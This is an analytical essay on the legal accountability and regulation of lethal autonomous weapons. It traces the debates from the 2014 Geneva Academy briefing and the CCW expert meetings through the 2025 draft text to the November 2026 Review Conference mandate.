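An accountability gap exists when a weapon causes an unlawful death and nobody can be held legally responsible. Civilian deaths in a lawful attack, however terrible, therefore do not create such a gap, whether a person or a machine fires the weapon.

Responsibility is already hard to assign when a drone has a pilot. Casey-Maslen asks whether it lies with the operator, the spotters on the ground, the people who chose the target, the lawyer who approved the strike, or all of them. He describes a February 2010 strike in Afghanistan that killed 23 civilians. The US military blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the drone's operators, reprimanded four officers and disciplined two junior ones. Any comparison with autonomous weapons should start from this limited accountability rather than assume that courts punish every wrongful killing.

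Each route to responsibility meets a different obstacle when the weapon is autonomous.

| Route | What has to be shown | Main obstacle | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or programmer | Usually intent and knowledge, for a war crime | Neither may have expected the attack | Name a responsible person before each use |
| Commander | A subordinate's crime that he should have prevented or punished | A machine cannot commit a crime | Extend the duty to machines under his command |
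| Company | A defect or other fault, under national law | The International Criminal Court tries only people, and national law may protect military contractors | Liability without proof of fault |
| State | A breach of international law by its forces | Few courts can hear the case | Compulsory investigation and compensation |
| Civil claim by victims | Fault and a link to the death | State immunity and secret software | Access to records, or a compensation fund |

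A commander who personally orders an unlawful attack is still responsible for the order. The obstacle in the table concerns the separate rule that makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates commit.

Christof Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, warned that autonomous weapons might be unacceptable because no adequate system of accountability could be devised. He nevertheless suggested assigning responsibility in advance, dividing it among several people, and requiring recording devices and a review of the footage after every lethal use.

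Recording would help investigators, but only if the state lets them see the recordings. Brehm cites reports that Israel constantly filmed the area covered by its remotely controlled guns on the Gaza border, while its army refused to say how many Palestinians the guns had killed. Naming a responsible person guarantees that there is someone to blame, but it would be unfair to convict an officer of a crime he could neither foresee nor prevent.

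The Briefing makes the simpler proposal that states eliminate the accountability gap by banning systems that are neither foreseeable nor under effective human control.

This has several advantages. A state that used a banned weapon would break the law by using it, so nobody would have to explain why the software had selected a particular bus. If states also made such use a crime, a prosecutor would have a fairly easy case against the person who ordered it. Commanders who used weapons that remained legal would find it harder to claim that they hadn't expected the harm. An officer who sends a weapon designed to recognise tanks down a busy road, knowing that half the vehicles it flags will be civilian, comes close to intending the harm to civilians.

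Read literally, the proposal would still leave gaps because it bans only weapons that fail both tests. It would allow a predictable weapon that nobody can recall, and an unpredictable one that an operator can stop.

Requiring both foreseeability and control would be better, but still not enough. Suppose a manufacturer warns in its manual that a weapon mistakes a certain tractor for a tank, but a commander does not read the warning and the weapon kills a farmer. The commander could have foreseen the error and stopped the attack, but carelessness is usually not a war crime. The state might have to answer for the farmer's death while no individual faced punishment.

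"Effective" control is also easy to claim. A supervisor may have too little time to use an override, as with Phalanx, and Heyns pointed out that the supervisor may also lack access to the information behind the machine's decisions. Such a supervisor could easily take the blame for a killing they could not prevent.

A ban would also leave state immunity and military secrecy in place. It would probably reduce the number of killings for which nobody can be punished, which is a good reason to support it, but the claim that it would remove any accountability gap is too strong.

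### Casey-Maslen's later chapters

In 2012 Casey-Maslen asked whether the manufacturer or the programmer of a fully autonomous drone would be responsible, and concluded that there were "far more questions than answers".

Casey-Maslen returned to the subject in *Drones and other unmanned weapons systems under international law* (Casey-Maslen, Homayounnejad and colleagues, 2018), which he wrote with Weizmann and two other lawyers. He wrote the introduction and the chapters on law enforcement, *jus ad bellum*, the right to life and international criminal law. Weizmann wrote the chapter on armed drones in armed conflict, Maziar Homayounnejad covered distinction and autonomous weapons, and Hilary Stauffer asked whether corporate liability could offer another path to accountability.

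The project had not published a long study of drones, but two of its three researchers helped to produce one. The division of labour suggests that Casey-Maslen was mainly interested in questions other than the rules on attack.

Of his chapters, only the one on criminal law has autonomous weapons in its title. The book's contents list shows that chapter's subject but not its argument, so it is unclear whether he had answered the question he asked in 2012.

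## Is existing law enough? The dispute at the UN meetings and where it stands in 2026

Governments still disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new law. On 21 November 2026, the CCW's member states gave a group of governmental experts until 2028 to draft an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the deadlock to a dispute over whether humanitarian law already regulates the weapons adequately. The same dispute divided the CCW's first expert meetings on the subject, held from 2014 to 2016.

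The Briefing took a position between the two sides. Weizmann relied on existing law, but argued that armies should not use a weapon until it demonstrably complied with that law. She also wanted states to ban systems that are neither foreseeable nor under effective human control.

### The two sides at the expert meetings

Matthew Waxman, the American law professor who spoke on humanitarian law in May 2014, thought existing law could deal with autonomous weapons. He, Anderson and Reisner argued that armies acquire autonomy in small steps. A ship's gun gets a faster computer, then a drone gets better software for recognising tanks, and there is no obvious point at which the army has bought a forbidden weapon. They argued that the rules on attack apply at every step and that weapons reviews can catch a bad design early. In their view, a ban would also rule out machines that might kill fewer civilians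 than soldiers do, and it would favour governments that cheat.

Schmitt thought it was too early to ban autonomous weapons because no one yet knew how well they would work. Melzer, who spoke on *jus ad bellum* and the Martens clause, also considered existing law adequate. The United States preferred national policies and better weapons reviews to a treaty. Sassòli made this side's best humanitarian argument, that machines might one day apply the law better than frightened soldiers.

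Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons before armies had them, as states had done with blinding lasers. A specific ban gives every army the same rule instead of leaving each to judge its own machines under general rules, and it may shame even governments that refuse to join.

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted the law to require such control over each individual attack. In its view, a person who presses a button whenever a computer tells him to isn't in control. To be in control, he needs a reliable weapon, accurate information about it and the place where he is using it, and enough time to intervene. The phrase caught on partly because governments could endorse it without saying how much control is meaningful.

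Heyns's 2013 report called for a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using the weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. A pause is much easier to obtain before armies have built their tactics around a weapon. But states have still not agreed on a framework, so the pause would have lasted at least thirteen years. Weizmann's condition was easier to satisfy, since a state could start using a weapon once it had shown that the weapon complied, without waiting for every other government.

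By April 2016 the Congressional Research Service (2016), which advises the US Congress, had sorted the objections into three types: that the risks outweigh the benefits, that the weapons may violate the law of war, and that machines should not make apparently discretionary decisions to kill. Showing that the weapons comply with the law would answer the second objection but not the third.

### From the meetings to a draft

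The CCW's members replaced the informal meetings with a formal group of governmental experts in 2016. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is the December 2025 version. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus.

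The report defines the weapons more broadly than Weizmann did. Its definition covers any system "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with lethal effect and without intervention by its human operator. Phalanx would probably count, because it can fire at a manned aircraft by itself, even if a sailor is watching and ready to override it.

In den Bosch explained the limits of this definition on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript. If officers choose a particular enemy formation themselves, a weapon they send against it appears to fall outside the definition. If they tell the same weapon to look for tanks and it chooses which ones to hit, it falls inside.

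### A human judgement or a lawful result?

People who think existing law is enough can point out that the rules on attack mostly concern what is hit and how many civilians die. If a machine makes these choices as well as a careful commander, it is hard to say who has been wronged. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that people could set cautious limits on civilian harm before launch. Human Rights Watch replied that someone has to judge whether harm is "excessive" in the circumstances, rather than measure it as a quantity, and that the circumstances may have changed by the time the weapon fires.

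Aurel Sari (2026), an international lawyer, makes this objection more precise for the duty to verify targets, which he breaks into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack, and identifying the individual target. Because the duty concerns the actual person or object, nobody can fully meet it when switching the weapon on. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. A commander may know that they are all lawful targets without knowing whether the object his sensor has found is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

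This refutes the simplest version of the existing-law position, in which a commander approves a category of target and has nothing more to verify, but it doesn't prove that a person must examine every target. Commanders already rely on scouts and radar. They could also rely on a machine if they had good evidence that it would tell the launcher from the van, in which case they would be judging the machine's reliability rather than each target.

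The 2025 draft required "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, including a human assessment of legal obligations. The final report still requires "control and human judgment", but governments interpret the phrase very differently. Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control. Russia also considers human control important, but it told a meeting in September that each state should choose the form of that control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Article 36 had wanted a standard that others could use to find fault with how an army uses its weapons, which isn't possible if each army sets its own.

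### Can anyone predict what the weapon will do?

A commander who limits a weapon to one valley for twenty minutes only has to predict what it will do there, not how it would behave everywhere. Weizmann's contrast between uncluttered and populated settings rests on this idea, and so does much of the 2025 draft. The draft prohibits use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Under it, states are to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system must also not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, which covers weapons that keep learning after their approval.

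These limits help only if testers know what they are testing. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the weapon may be a network in which one sensor finds a possible target, a program elsewhere analyses the data, and the closest launcher fires. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which parts make up the weapon.

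An army with ten kinds of sensor, five analysis programs and eight launchers has 400 possible combinations. Testing the tank recogniser in the earlier example took about 30,000 civilian vehicles, and repeating the test for every combination would take 12 million. In practice, engineers would test the components separately, and many results would apply to other combinations. But they could easily miss errors that appear only when a particular sensor feeds a particular program.

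The ICRC would reduce the problem by allowing only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The restriction would prevent many such mistakes, but it would not solve the problem of surrendering crews. Earlier drafts contained such a limit, but it was gone by the summer of 2026.

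### Who checks the national reviews?

Governments that trust national reviews have a fair point about secrecy. No army will show its rivals how its target recognition works, even under a ban. A drone that a pilot controls may look identical from the outside to one that chooses its own targets, so inspectors enforcing a treaty would also need to see the software.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that it would at least give every reviewer the same test. At present, two states can review the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions without publishing either.

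The December 2025 draft said only that states "should" conduct reviews and encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily. The wording was apparently stronger by the last day of the talks, because Turkey listed the paragraph on reviews among those using "must". Turkey added that each state would carry out reviews according to its own obligations. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I and does not accept that the paragraph reflects customary law, so in its view "must" creates no new obligation for it. It also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data.

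A state could publish its test conditions and error rates without publishing code. That would give other governments some reason to believe that a weapon complies, as Weizmann's word "demonstrably" seems to require. An enemy could also learn from the error rates where the weapon is weak. This is a serious objection, but it applies less to the test methods.

### The Martens clause

Human Rights Watch argues that the Martens clause already counts against autonomous weapons. No treaty deals with them specifically, so the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience should apply. A machine has no compassion, and many people are horrified by the idea of being killed by one.

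Lawyers on the other side deny that there is a gap, because distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon. They can also cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court called the Martens Clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology but did not declare nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. The clause alone is therefore unlikely to make autonomous drones unlawful.

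Votes in the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, may be the best recent evidence of public conscience. The Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and another by 166 to 3 a year later. Because both mainly called for reports and consultations, a vote for them cannot show that a government thinks the weapons are already illegal. The United States voted for both while opposing a binding treaty, and then voted against the 2025 resolution.

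The December 2025 draft repeats the version of the clause in the CCW's preamble almost word for word. Both sides could accept this because it does not resolve their disagreement. The clause gives states a good reason to negotiate, but it is weak evidence that they have already banned anything.

### Dignity

Some people would object to these weapons even if the machines never made a mistake. Heyns argued that a person should not be killed unless another human being has considered whether to take that life. In 2026, an ICRC expert similarly warned that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

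The usual reply to the dignity argument is that a gunner who fires at a map reference doesn't consider the individuals standing there either, and hardly anyone thinks artillery unlawfully violates their dignity. Civilians might also prefer an accurate machine to a careless soldier. Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner at least decided to fire at that place and time, and could have refused. The difference is real, but it is small if he knew nothing about the people he was shelling.

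The ICRC also makes an argument that does not depend on dignity. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful killing, especially of soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that such weapons could spread to the police, who are bound by stricter rules on force. This is probably the better argument to put to sceptical governments, because they can accept it without agreeing on what dignity requires. Its weakness is that better machines might not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing, which would leave only the concern about police use.

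The ICRC therefore wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The draft that the experts took into their last session contained no such ban.

### Weapons in use

In 2014 Weizmann reported that none of the systems described in the Briefing was believed to select and engage targets autonomously. By June 2026 the ICRC was describing autonomous weapons as "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*.

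The two statements make the change look bigger than it was, because Weizmann's narrower definition left out systems that navies had used for decades.

But since 2014, activists have reported that some armies have sent drones able to strike independently into conflict zones in a few instances, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had killed someone while operating this way.

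In August 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they identified as machines autonomously targeting people (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). Their warning is compatible with the claim that autonomous weapons are already in use, since most of the established uses are against missiles, radars and ships.

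These reports weaken the argument that regulation is premature, but they don't show that existing law has failed. Showing that would require data on how often the weapons hit the wrong target and whether anyone investigated, which the armies using them have little reason to publish.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Both sides found something they could use in the experts' September report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that it does not reflect all the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions or restrictions.

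Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the CCW's Review Conference in November open negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. Because the CCW decides by consensus, the 98 states could not outvote them.

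The compromise gives the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument, after which they will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The complaint seems fair about new law, since any state that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028. Still, governments now have an agreed text to debate, which they did not have in 2014.

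Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. They would get clearer rules sooner, but those rules would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia stayed out of both earlier treaties.

### The 2014 analysis and the current text

Several of Weizmann's ideas appear in the 2025 draft in some form.

| Subject | Geneva Academy, 2014 | CCW draft, December 2025 |
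|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban systems neither foreseeable nor under effective human control | No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited |
| Place of use | Compliance easier in uncluttered settings | Limits on area, duration and types of target |
| Human judgement | A person assesses proportionality before launch | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control |
| Weapons reviews | Demonstrate compliance before use and share good practice | Review before deployment and after major changes, with voluntary exchange of practices |
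| Responsibility | Close the accountability gap through the ban | Human chain of command and internal investigations |
| Policing and force between states | Part of the project | No specific rules |

There is no good evidence that these ideas came from the Academy. The draft does not mention the Academy, and when in den Bosch presented the final report he thanked "academia" without naming any institution. The ICRC is a more likely source for the general structure, because it took part in the talks and has urged states since 2021 to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Casey-Maslen's documented part in the first expert meeting is too small to strengthen the case for the Academy.

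As with the 2014 agenda, coverage of policing and force between states would be better evidence of the Academy's influence, but the draft has no specific rules on either.
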